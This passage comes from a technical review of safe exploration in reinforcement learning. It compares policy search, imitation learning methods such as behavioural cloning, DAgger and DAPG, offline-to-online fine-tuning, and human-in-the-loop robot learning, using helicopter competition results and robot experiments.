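Lehman and colleagues tried three ways of measuring sensitivity. One averages the gradient's absolute value over the stored inputs, which needs a separate calculation for each input. A faster version adds up the gradients first, so it can underestimate the sensitivity of a weight that raises an output in some states and lowers it in others. The third uses second derivatives of D. They compared these methods with ordinary mutation, which adds the same amount of random noise to every weight.

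| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling whether a sequence of four bits has an odd number of ones | Recurrent, about 1,300 weights | Gradient versions learned faster; ordinary mutation failed in 3 of 20 runs |
| Steering a wheeled robot through a maze | 16 hidden layers, 1,266 weights | Only the absolute-gradient version solved it in all 20 runs; the summed version did no better than ordinary mutation |
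| The same maze with much larger networks | 32 to 101 layers, up to about a million weights | The summed version solved it more often than ordinary mutation or the second-derivative version |
| A maze seen from above, as raw pixels | 17 trainable layers, 25,805 weights | The summed and second-derivative versions solved it consistently and needed fewer trials |
| The same maze from a first-person view | 20,573 weights | Both versions solved it more often than ordinary mutation over 30 runs |

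Rescaling did poorly in the robot maze. It shrinks or stretches the whole mutation at once, so a few sensitive weights can still dominate the effect. Lehman and colleagues also tested whether the gradient-based mutations were gentler. They mutated each network that had solved the bit task fifty times with each method and measured how much of its performance remained. The gradient-based mutations preserved more performance, whichever method had produced the network.

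The experiments by Lehman and colleagues are good evidence that small random changes in weights can wreck a policy and that designers can make this less likely. They are much weaker evidence about damage, because "safe" here means that the outputs change little, and nothing in these tasks could break. Lehman and colleagues also tuned the mutation strength separately for each method and task by trying a grid of values, which would require many flights on a real helicopter.

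Like TRPO's limit, the divergence is an average over visited states, so it can miss large changes near error states. A mutation that changes one control by a full unit on only 6 of 6,000 steps has a divergence of 0.001, about the same as one that changes the control by 0.03 on every step. If the parent was correcting for a gust on those six steps, the first mutation is far more dangerous. The average also excludes states that the parent never reached.

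Small changes to every action can add up to a large change in the flight. If a mutation gives the helicopter an extra sideways acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared and nothing corrects it, the helicopter drifts 20 metres in 63 seconds. A policy that responds to the helicopter's position would cancel most of this drift, but a mutation could just as easily weaken that response. A limit on how much a mutation changes the policy's output therefore needs a separate check on where the helicopter goes.

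### Fewer parameters and a ready-made controller

Kober and colleagues point out that the best policy often has far fewer parameters than its value function. Their example is linear quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The value function's parameters grow in number with the square of the number of state variables, while the policy's grow only linearly. The linear helicopter policy has 48 weights, whereas a quadratic value function for the same task needs 78 coefficients, and one that also takes the action as input needs 136. With a hundred state variables, the policy would need 400 weights and the value function 5,050 coefficients.

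Having fewer parameters usually means the search needs fewer trials. It also lets engineers rule out some behaviour in advance, for example by leaving out the connection between altitude and the tail rotor. But this advantage depends on the design, since a policy can also be a neural network with a million weights. A small policy may also be too simple to cope with conditions it hasn't met, as in the helicopter competitions.

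An engineer can also write an existing controller directly into a policy. If the controller computes each control as a weighted sum of the state variables, a single-layer network with the same weights behaves identically from its first flight. Kober and colleagues list this as one of the advantages of policy search, since experts can use their knowledge to choose both a policy's structure and its initial parameters.

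Copying the controller with a value function is harder. A greedy agent copies the controller only if it gives the controller's action the highest estimated value in every state. The engineer therefore needs sensible estimates for the actions the controller never takes, and a record of its flights contains no data on those. This argument does bear on risk, because an agent that starts by copying the controller begins with tested behaviour, at least on its first flight.

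### Continuous controls

A helicopter has four continuous controls, and a policy network can output a setting for each directly. A greedy value-based agent that considers ten settings per control has to compare 10,000 combinations before every action, or 100 million with a hundred settings per control. Kober and colleagues say that with many action dimensions, finding the best action for one state from a value function can be as hard as computing an improved policy for all states.

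This argument is about computation, and it affects risk mainly where the alternative would be a coarse set of actions, which could make the helicopter lurch between settings. Kober and colleagues also list dozens of robot projects that used value functions, so the difficulty does not rule them out.

How the agent explores probably matters more. Deisenroth and colleagues distinguish exploration in action space, as in REINFORCE, from exploration in parameter space, as in evolution strategies. If the parameters stay fixed during a flight, the controls stay smooth, which puts less stress on the motors and joints. But a bad set of parameters then affects the whole flight, whereas a bad disturbance to a single action may last only a fiftieth of a second.

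### Rehearsing in a learned model

Model-based policy search can try thousands of policies in simulation and run only the best on the real machine. In 2001, Drew Bagnell and Jeff Schneider used it on a helicopter at Carnegie Mellon University. Kober and colleagues report that Bagnell and Schneider learned a robust flight controller with Nelder–Mead, a search method that keeps a small set of candidate parameter settings and repeatedly replaces the worst. The method needs only each candidate's return, so it works with almost any simulator. According to later work by Ng and colleagues, the project controlled only the tilt of the main rotor.

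Ng and colleagues went further and controlled all four channels of a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter about 3.6 metres long and worth about $70,000. A human pilot flew it for several minutes while instruments recorded its state and controls. They used 339 seconds of this data to fit a model and another 140 to test it. The model predicts how the state will change over the next fiftieth of a second by fitting a linear function to the recorded data, giving the most weight to moments that resemble the present one. It also includes some known physics, such as that a helicopter handles the same way whether it faces north or east.

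Their policy was a small network whose connections they chose by hand. The forward tilt of the rotor, for example, depended only on the forward position error, the forward speed and the pitch of the aircraft. They then used PEGASUS to search for good weights, testing each candidate on thirty simulated flights of 35 seconds each.

Unusually, the simulator treated a breakdown in its prediction calculation as a crash, ending the flight and deducting 50,000 points. Such a breakdown can happen when too little of the recorded data resembles the current state, so the penalty gave the search a strong reason to stay in conditions that the pilot's data covered. This is a simple protection against a policy that succeeds only because the model is wrong.

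Before relying on the model to fly the helicopter, Ng and colleagues also compared its predictions with the test data over several lengths of time and checked that the real state rarely left the predicted range. On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable, and it hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. An extended version later flew three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a model helicopter competition.

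The successful first flight of Ng and colleagues' helicopter is the best evidence that policy search can work on a dangerous machine without crashing it during learning. All the failures happened in simulation. But a successful first flight cannot establish a crash rate, and Ng and colleagues don't report one. They also mention that an earlier attempt to control the same helicopter with a different method, μ-synthesis, succeeded in simulation but failed on the aircraft. They warn against reading too much into that failure, but it is consistent with Kober and colleagues' warning that small model errors can accumulate into substantially different behaviour, at least in highly dynamic tasks.

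Most of the protection here came from the pilot's data, the penalty for straying from that data, and the checks on the model. An engineer could use all three with a value-based method too. Policy search made the problem easier by reducing it to finding a modest number of weights.

### The 2008 competition

The two entries that García and Fernández listed as policy search came from the 2008 and 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competitions, where programs learned to hover a simulated helicopter. The organisers changed the wind from run to run and kept the details secret. In 2008, each run had a steady wind of up to 5 metres per second along each of two horizontal axes. Entrants received ten example winds for training, and the final test used fifteen new winds, with 1,000 flights in each.

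A full flight lasted ten minutes. The helicopter was counted as crashed if it strayed more than 20 metres from its target, moved faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, turned more than 30 degrees from its proper orientation or spun too fast. The agent then received the worst possible reward for the rest of the ten minutes. An agent that crashed at take-off lost about 10 million points, while one good method lost about 216 points per flight in the following year's winds when it didn't crash.

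The competition software came with a baseline policy that never crashed but couldn't hold the helicopter consistently near the target. *Neuroevolutionary reinforcement learning for generalized helicopter control* (Koppejan and Whiteson, 2009) describes the winning entry, from the University of Amsterdam. To prepare, the team evolved neural networks for individual winds and compared networks that started from the baseline policy with networks that started with all weights at zero. They ran each version ten times in each of the ten training winds.

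Starting from the baseline policy made evolution much faster, though single-layer networks ended with nearly identical scores either way. Experts had designed a network with hidden layers for helicopters, and it gave the best results of all when it started from the baseline policy. Without that start, most of its runs eventually did about as well, but a few got stuck at policies so bad that its average was the worst of all. These results measure reward in a simulator and don't count crashes during evolution.

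The same experiments provide mixed evidence on small policies. The single-layer networks, which were simpler, often crashed in winds they had not evolved for. None of the expert-designed networks crashed in any of the ten training winds, although their losses were about ten times as high across those winds as in the wind each had evolved for. Expert design clearly helped, and two algorithms that could also evolve a network's structure found nothing better.

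Evolving one good policy took tens of thousands of simulated flights, and many candidates performed badly or crashed. The Amsterdam team therefore evolved all its policies before the competition, one for each training wind. In each test wind, the agent flew each of the ten policies once, chose the one with the highest return, and used it for the remaining 990 flights.

The winning agent thus did no policy search during the scored flights. It chose among ten fixed policies that had already proved robust in other winds. The entry never crashed, and every rival lost at least a hundred times as many points. (Whiteson was also one of the competition's organisers, though the strategy used only the ten winds that all entrants had.)

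The Madrid entry is a better test of gradual search. In *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Martín H. and de Lope (2009) describe the method they developed for the 2008 competition, which also evolved neural networks, but did so during the test flights. It started from the baseline policy and restricted mutation and crossover (the recombination of two networks) to very small changes. It kept up with the Amsterdam entry for about a third of the test, but then crashed three times, which left it in fourth place.

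There were three crashes in 15,000 flights, or one in 5,000, so cautious evolution on the task itself is possible. But a safe start and small changes did not prevent every crash, and on a real helicopter each crash would have required a new aircraft.

### The 2009 competition

In 2009 the organisers made the wind rise and fall during each flight, which caused problems for the previous year's winning strategy. When the Amsterdam team tried that strategy on the training winds, policies evolved for one wind crashed in another in about a tenth of the runs.

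By then the team had developed an alternative that learned a model from flight data and evolved new policies in that model. It had outperformed the simple strategy in the steady winds of 2008, as long as it updated the model after each flight. With data from only one flight, it did worse. In the changing winds of 2009, it didn't crash in 80 training runs, but its model couldn't represent a changing wind, and it lost about 448 points per flight.

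The Amsterdam entry for 2009 combined the two approaches. In each test wind, it first flew two specialised policies that had never crashed in training. It fitted a model to the data from those flights, evolved three more policies in that model and flew each of them once. It then continued with the best of the five. If the helicopter's position, speed or rate of turn left a narrow range around zero, it switched to a "generic" fallback policy that the team had evolved for windless conditions.

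The Amsterdam entry came first in 19 of the 20 test winds. In the last wind, it crashed on its third flight while trying a policy from the model. The fallback policy took over but could not prevent the crash, and that single crash dropped the entry to second place. An updated Madrid agent won without crashing, although it had lost 85% more points than the Amsterdam entry over the first 19 winds.

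| Entry | Scored flights | Crashes | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2008 | 15,000 | 0 | 1st |
| Madrid, 2008 | 15,000 | 3 | 4th |
| Amsterdam, 2009 | 20,000 | 1 | 2nd |
| Madrid, 2009 | 20,000 | 0 | 1st |

The 2009 result depended partly on luck. In later tests, the Amsterdam method crashed in about 1% of runs, which implies an 18% chance of at least one crash in twenty winds. The Madrid agent's clean record is also limited evidence of safety, because an agent that crashes in 10% of all possible winds would still have a 12% chance of getting through twenty without a crash.

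When the Amsterdam team replaced the generic fallback with the supplied baseline policy, the agent completed 300 runs without crashing. The baseline policy hovered less accurately, but it was better at recovering from trouble. The team concluded that its warning system had detected danger early enough and that the fallback policy had been the weak part.

García and Fernández say the 2009 winner used a particular form of bootstrapping, in which several networks that copied error-free teachers joined the initial population. They cite a paper by Martín H. and de Lope, who write in the abstract that they developed the method for the 2008 competition. The agent that won in 2009 was a later version. The Amsterdam team tried to reproduce that later version and obtained the training code, but the Madrid team could not supply the final weights or enough detail about how it had trained them. So nobody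 can check how much the teachers contributed or how many simulated helicopters crashed during training.

### What the scores measured

Every test flight in the competition counted, including those that an agent used to try out new policies, so crashes during learning affected the ranking. The Amsterdam entry lost first place in 2009 because of a crash on the third flight of a run, when it was still choosing a policy. García and Fernández are therefore mistaken when they say that the competition judged performance after the learning phase.

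The organisers also intended this. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), several of whom had helped to run the 2008 event, explain in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* that varying the task was meant to encourage programs that learn as they go and discourage those that simply contained a solution for one known task. They call learning on-line if the rewards an agent collects while learning matter as much as the policy it ends up with. They give the total reward over a run as an example of a suitable score, and say the 2009 competition also varied its tasks in this way. Whiteson, Tanner and White, in *The Reinforcement Learning Competitions*, likewise describe the aim of the 2008 design as encouraging robust learning methods.

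García and Fernández are right in a narrower sense. The teams did much of their learning before the scored test, on training winds in a simulator. The 2008 Amsterdam entry used only ten flights in each test wind to adapt, but each policy it chose from had taken tens of thousands of simulated flights to develop, and crashes in those flights carried no penalty. For a real helicopter without a good simulator, that preparation would have been the most dangerous part of the project.

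García and Fernández also infer from the Madrid agent's victory that it must have reduced crashes, since crashes lose so many points. The reported crash counts support this inference in this case, but total reward is an unreliable way to count crashes. The penalty depends on the time remaining, so a crash at take-off loses about as many points as 600 crashes in the final second of a flight. An agent can also lose many points without crashing. In 2008, one of the Amsterdam entry's rivals never crashed but lost at least a hundred times as many points as the Amsterdam entry.

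All these results also come from a simulator in which some policies never crashed in any wind. The agents could use such a policy to collect data or to take over in danger, but a designer facing a new machine may not have one. The Amsterdam team later tested this case by varying the helicopter itself. They drew each of twelve coefficients in its equations of motion from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30% of the usual value. Policies evolved for the standard helicopter then often crashed, so even the first flight to collect data was dangerous. Evolving the initial policy on many randomly drawn helicopters reduced the losses when the team allocated the simulated flights efficiently, but they had to know in advance how the helicopters would vary.

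## How does a learner get a safe starting policy?

The organisers of the helicopter competitions supplied a starting policy that never crashed. Most engineers have to build their own from what they have, such as recordings of a person doing the task or a controller that works tolerably well. The methods for doing this differ in what they need and in how close the resulting policy comes to being as safe as the person or controller it is based on.

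### Copying a teacher

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. A teacher performs the task while instruments record every state and action, and a program then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible:

maximise Σ log π_θ(a | x)

with the sum over all recorded pairs. The program needs no rewards and no trial and error, so the copying itself can't damage anything. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution of fixed width, the program is simply fitting the mean to the teacher's actions by least squares.

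If the width can vary too, copying also determines how much the learner will explore. In the motor example, copying a steady teacher makes learning safer but much slower. Suppose the teacher chooses speeds that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The copied policy has the same mean and spread, so the breaking speed of 2 is fifteen standard deviations away and the motor practically never breaks. But a KL limit of 0.02 now lets the mean move only 0.02 per update, compared with 0.1 before. If the spread stays the same, the search needs about sixty updates to reach its optimum near 1.72, where about 0.27% of trials break the motor.

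Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, tried cloning on a harder problem, a simulated robot hand with 24 independently controlled movements. The hand had to carry a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a door or turn a pen to a given orientation. They collected 25 successful demonstrations of each task, mostly from a person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset. The copied policies usually failed. The hammering policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

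### Adding demonstrations to the policy gradient

Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used the demonstrations twice. Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient or DAPG, starts from the copied policy and then follows a gradient with two parts:

Σ A(x, a) ∇log π_θ(a | x) + Σ w ∇log π_θ(a | x)

The sum on the left runs over the learner's own attempts and is the usual policy gradient. The one on the right runs over the demonstrations and pulls the policy towards the teacher's actions. The weight is

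w = 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ × (highest advantage in the learner's latest attempts)

where k counts the updates so far. The factor 0.95ᵏ halves about every 14 updates and is down to 7% after 52. Early on, the teacher's actions are probably at least as good as the learner's, so the pull helps. Later it would hold back a learner that could do better than its teacher.

The following figures give the hours of robot time each method needed to reach a 90% success rate.

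| Task | DAPG, reward only for success | No demonstrations, hand-designed reward | No demonstrations, reward only for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16 | never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that DAPG learned the ball-moving task almost 30 times faster than learning from scratch, but these figures give a factor of 17. The factor for the pen task is closer, at 29. However, the pen demonstrations came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning over many iterations, and the 3.3 hours don't include that training.

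All these hours were simulated. Each update used 200 two-second attempts, so the hand tried to move the ball about 10,400 times with demonstrations and 176,000 times without. Fewer attempts mean fewer chances to break something, but the researchers measured success and didn't count drops or collisions. They also found that policies trained with demonstrations coped better with objects of a different weight or size, but this benefit comes after learning. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later tested the method on real hardware and found it a practical way to speed up learning.

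DAPG is policy search in the strict sense, since it follows an estimated gradient of the return with respect to the policy's own parameters.

### Letting a guide act first

A learner can also use a teacher's policy without copying it. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an existing "guide policy" begins each episode and the learner finishes it. The guide can be a hand-written program, as long as it does better than chance. In an episode of H steps, the guide acts for the first h steps and the learner for the remaining H − h. At first h equals H. Whenever the two together perform well enough, the algorithm lowers h, so the learner practises the end of the task before the beginning and eventually performs the whole task.

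Letting a guide policy act first can save a great deal of exploration. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each step, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent choosing at random finds that sequence about once in a million episodes. If a guide completes the first 19 steps, the learner has only two actions to try, and once it knows the last step it can move on to the one before. Uchendu and colleagues prove that the number of trials that simple random exploration needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With a guide, the growth can be polynomial, provided the guide visits the states that an optimal policy would visit, even if it chooses poor actions there.

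These results measure the number of trials, not the damage done during them. At every stage, the learner takes over in states where it has little practice, and the guide does not take control back. If the guide flies a helicopter for the first 5,900 of 6,000 steps, the learner still flies it for the last ten seconds, which is long enough to crash. The method is therefore safest where handing over early would do little harm, such as when a robot arm reaches for a soft object.

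### Correcting a fixed controller

Residual policy learning keeps the old controller for good and learns only what to add to it:

a = c(x) + f_θ(x)

Here c is the controller and f_θ is a network that outputs zero at the start, so the first flight matches the controller's apart from exploration noise. This works even when the controller is a long program that nobody could rewrite as network weights. Policy search can adjust θ like any other parameters.

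An engineer can also cap the correction, for example by letting f_θ move each control at most 10% of its range from the controller's setting. But a steady 10% push in the wrong direction may still tip a helicopter over. A tight cap also rules out any better policy that differs a lot from the controller, while without a cap the network can learn to cancel the controller altogether.

### Fitting a model or a value function

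Demonstrations can also provide data for modeling how the machine behaves, as the pilot's flights did for the Yamaha helicopter. García and Fernández describe a similar approach by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a program fits the model to all the trajectories recorded so far, including the teacher's demonstrations and test flights of the learned policies.

A clone learns only what the teacher did, but a model also predicts what would happen after other actions. A search in the model can therefore find a way to recover from a tilt the teacher never got into, if the model is accurate there. García and Fernández note that the learner can outperform its teacher this way, although the quality of the demonstrations still heavily limits it.

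Other researchers have used demonstrations to fill in a starting value function. García and Fernández report that in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, good initial values drastically reduced how often the agent ran into obstacles. This is one of the few results on initialisation that measure something like damage. They add that initial values are easy to supply when the agent stores its values in a table, but may be very hard or impossible to supply for a more complex representation. Engineers can sometimes use a starting point from a related task instead, but somebody must have learned that task safely.

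### How a safe teacher can produce an unsafe copy

Suppose a copied policy makes a mistake in one in a thousand of the states its teacher visits. If it stayed in those states, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps. But a single mistake can take it to a state missing from the teacher's demonstrations. It has no data there, so it may make another mistake and end up even further from the states the teacher visited.

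Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the harm. If every step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the rate of mistakes in the teacher's states. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times the 0.1 that one might expect.

This can happen. Suppose the copy makes all its mistakes at the first step, where it goes wrong 10% of the time. Its average error rate over 100 steps is then 0.001. If a wrong first action leads to a state from which every step costs 1, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly and each one ruins the rest of the episode, it is about 5. For a helicopter flight of 6,000 steps at the same error rate, the formula gives 36,000, but the worst possible flight would cost only 6,000, so the bound is uninformative.

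Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy to copy the teacher. That policy then performs the task while the teacher says what they would have done in each state it reaches. The program adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. The data then include the states that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

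One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Plain cloning didn't improve with more demonstrations, because the expert's laps were so alike that none included a recovery from the edge. An earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and had stopped falling after 15. In a second game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some way off, so the cloned player had no examples of jumping from close up and often got stuck against them.

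Falls per lap count failures directly, so they are better evidence about safety than a success rate. But the count covers the policies after each round of training, and the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. On a real machine, the learner would have to get into a dangerous situation before the teacher could show it how to recover. DAgger can reduce this danger by letting the teacher choose some of the actions, especially in early rounds.

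DAgger's advantage also depends on being able to recover from mistakes, and risky domains contain mistakes from which no teacher can recover. Ross and colleagues show that a policy with mistake rate ε in the states it visits itself adds at most uTε to the teacher's cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover at once, u is about 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.1. If one wrong action destroys the machine, u can be as high as 100 and the extra cost can again reach 10.

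### When copies stay close and when they drift

Ross and Bagnell derived their bound from a given rate of mistakes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead asked how well a learner can copy a policy from n episodes of demonstration, and reached a more favourable answer.

Their analysis concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the sum of logarithms given earlier. For one episode, that sum is the logarithm of the probability that the policy repeats every one of the teacher's actions. A policy that scores well is therefore unlikely to deviate anywhere in the episode, and even if it does, it can lose no more than R, the range of the total reward. For a deterministic teacher, the expected loss is at most of the order of

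R log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the program can choose from. The length of the episode doesn't appear.

If the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then R = 1 and the loss is the copy's extra probability of crashing. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrated flights, the formula gives about 0.014, up to a constant factor, whether the flights last 100 steps or 6,000.

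The result requires that the teacher's exact policy be among the candidates and that the same parameters apply at every step. If the program learns a separate policy for each step and each step has its own reward, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the teacher chooses actions at random. When the result's requirements hold, Foster and colleagues prove that asking the teacher during learning, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement, though they accept that it probably helps in practice. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

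Continuous controls are a harder case. If a teacher sets the rotor to 0.500 and the copy always sets it to 0.501, a count of exact matches would mark the copy wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that deterministic policies with continuous actions therefore cannot achieve the kind of accuracy Foster and colleagues assume. The outcome depends on whether small differences grow or shrink. A difference of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 after 100 steps.

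Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such exponential growth can occur even with a smooth, deterministic teacher and a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. In their proof, the demonstrations given to the program could have come from either of two systems. Each system has its own teacher, whose behaviour keeps that system stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the teacher poorly. Any smooth, deterministic copy that imitates well therefore makes one of the two systems unstable.

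In a simulation of one such system, using random controls or none caused larger errors at first, but over time did better than every learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in error. This matters for a hovering helicopter, which doesn't return to its position unless something steers it.

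The result for stable systems doesn't cover policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, or policies with more complex randomness. In the simulation, both did better than plain cloning. Plain cloning is also enough if the demonstrations are varied enough, even in a system that only the teacher keeps stable. Rajeswaran and colleagues did something like this when they added small random movements to the hand during their demonstrations. On a dangerous machine, though, the teacher would have to deliberately fly a little badly to provide that variety.

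### Why performance can drop when learning begins

Even a good copy can get worse as soon as it starts to learn. Many modern algorithms are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic) that rates its actions. Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy to a medium level of performance, replaced its critic with a randomly initialized one, and continued training. Performance fell because the policy was updated using the new critic's meaningless ratings.

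They observe that copying a teacher works well as a start for policy search but generally not for methods that need a value function. A policy search algorithm loses this advantage once it relies on its critic's predictions instead of measured returns.

An obvious solution is offline reinforcement learning, which trains the critic in advance on recorded data. The record contains few bad actions, so the critic may overrate actions that nobody has tried. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by giving such actions low values. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that these low values create a new problem.

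Suppose the starting policy's usual action is worth 50, but the cautious critic estimates it at 5. The agent tries another action worth only 20. The critic's estimate for that action rises towards 20, well above 5, so the policy switches to the worse action. So in CQL, the drop in performance comes from values that are too low rather than too high. In a simulated pick-and-place task, performance recovered only as the values returned to a realistic scale.

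Nakamoto and colleagues therefore set a floor. They require the critic's estimate for the learned policy to be at least V^μ(x), the value of a reference policy μ, such as the one that produced the data:

E[Q(x, a)] ≥ V^μ(x)

If the reference policy in the example is worth 40, the estimate of 5 rises to at least 40, and the action worth 20 no longer looks attractive. An action worth 45 might still look attractive, so the floor limits the drop but doesn't rule it out. Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

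Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied learners that no longer have the recorded data. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and another offline method fell to nearly 0% at the start of online learning and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell at first, then recovered, but the method had difficulty improving beyond its starting level. When the learner reached states outside the old data, the critic gave them very low values, and its updates spread those low values to the states before them.

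In their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning, the starting policy first acts for 5,000 steps without changing. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm then learns from this new experience and everything that follows, so the critic can correct its values on states that the policy visits. Zhou and colleagues report faster learning and higher final performance than earlier methods, including those that kept the old data. The remedy should also suit a risky domain, because the machine faces only the starting policy's risk during those steps, and 5,000 steps are fewer than one full helicopter flight contains.

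None of these experiments measured damage. In a simulated kitchen, a success rate of zero means the robot doesn't finish its task, whereas a helicopter whose policy got that much worse would probably crash. Zhou and colleagues also say that some initial drop may be unavoidable where a minor change in an action causes a huge change in return. Minor changes have this effect close to an error state.

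### Learning on real robots

Robots have recently learned difficult real-world tasks from a few demonstrations. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present HIL-SERL, a system whose tasks include installing parts on a computer motherboard, assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. The robots reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of the tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Their success rates averaged about twice those of robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

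HIL-SERL uses demonstrations, usually 20 to 30 per task, as reinforcement learning data instead of first training a policy to imitate them. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience. A person watches the robot and can take over with a hand-held controller, and HIL-SERL also learns from these corrections. The reward is 1 if a classifier labels the task complete and 0 otherwise.

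Safety comes mostly from other parts of the system. Luo and colleagues say the low-level controller must be safe enough for the algorithm to explore with random actions. In tasks that involve contact, the controller limits the commands that reach the arm. A person can also step in before something breaks. Luo and colleagues report success rates and speed but not damage, so we can't tell from their figures how many parts the robots broke or how many accidents the person prevented.

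HIL-SERL is policy search only in the broad sense. It adjusts a policy's parameters, but it uses a learned value function to determine which actions to favour. For some tasks, it also uses a purely value-based method to decide when to open and close the gripper. Its success is therefore better evidence that demonstrations and human correction help than that policy search does.

Later systems extend this approach to large pretrained policies. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), ConRFT combines behavioural cloning with Q-learning, while HAPO uses human interventions to steer a pretrained model away from unsatisfactory movements. *ReF-HIL* (2026) begins with 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real arm and measures the robot's success, efficiency and need for human intervention. Interventions are a better clue to danger than success rates, since a person often steps in when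 something is about to go wrong. But the number of interventions isn't a count of damage either, because people also intervene when a robot is merely stuck.

Some robots now start with much more than a few demonstrations. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the policies succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts on every task tested. However, a policy that fails one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a risky domain, even if in a factory it might only mean a few dropped parts.

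*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) shows more clearly how much reinforcement learning can improve a policy trained on demonstrations. With 40 to 200 demonstrations per task, supervised training alone gave an average success rate of 43.4% on four real-robot tasks. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned world model raised it to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for π0.5, the best rival model. The improved policy still failed about a quarter of the time. Both this method and EXPO-FT use reinforcement learning to improve an existing policy, so they fit García and Fernández's broad definition of policy search. Both papers report success rates but don't count damage.

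### What a good start leaves open

García and Fernández warn that if the initial knowledge doesn't cover all the important states, the agent may end up with a poor policy. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) describes an experiment with DAPG in which performance fell sharply outside familiar states. A policy that learned to move a ball in a region 0.3 metres wide succeeded there more than 95% of the time, but only 69% of the time over the full width of 0.5 metres. If the two regions differ only in width and the test positions were spread evenly, the policy succeeded on only about 30% of positions outside its training region.

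A starting policy can also bias the search towards a poor solution, as it did with the table tennis strokes. DAPG reduces one source of this bias by giving the demonstrations less weight as training continues, but the policy still starts close to the teacher's behaviour.

Demonstrations also don't protect the learner once it leaves the region they cover. For example, an autopilot copied from demonstrations might never have tilted a helicopter by more than five degrees. If steeper tilts bring the helicopter back to its target faster, the search will increase the tilt a little with each update. Each increase raises the return until the helicopter reaches an angle from which it can't recover, and the demonstrations contain no information about where that angle is. García and Fernández conclude that initial knowledge alone can't prevent such situations, and that the agent needs a further mechanism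 to keep its later exploration away from catastrophic states.

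## What protects the learner when it explores beyond its starting knowledge?

In PI-SRL, the method García and Fernández proposed in their article on safe exploration, the teacher remains available after learning begins. The agent experiments in states that resemble its past experience, and the teacher acts in all others. This works only if the agent can tell familiar states from unfamiliar ones and the teacher can return it to safety.

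### Known and unknown states

In PI-SRL, the policy is a list of cases. Each case holds a state the agent has met, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. When the agent reaches a new state x, it looks for the nearest stored state xᵢ, using the ordinary straight-line distance

d(x, xᵢ) = √Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

where j runs over the state variables. If the distance is no more than a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the agent uses the action stored in that case. Otherwise the state is unknown and the teacher chooses. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between one state and the next while the teacher performs the task, which gave 0.3 for the helicopter.

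The resulting risk function is 0 in known states and 1 in unknown ones. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of crashing, whereas this function marks only whether a state is unknown, and many unknown states may be harmless. However, the agent can compute it without ever having crashed. The method assumes that error states are always unknown, that nearby states call for similar actions, and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

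### Why 600,000 demonstrations were not enough

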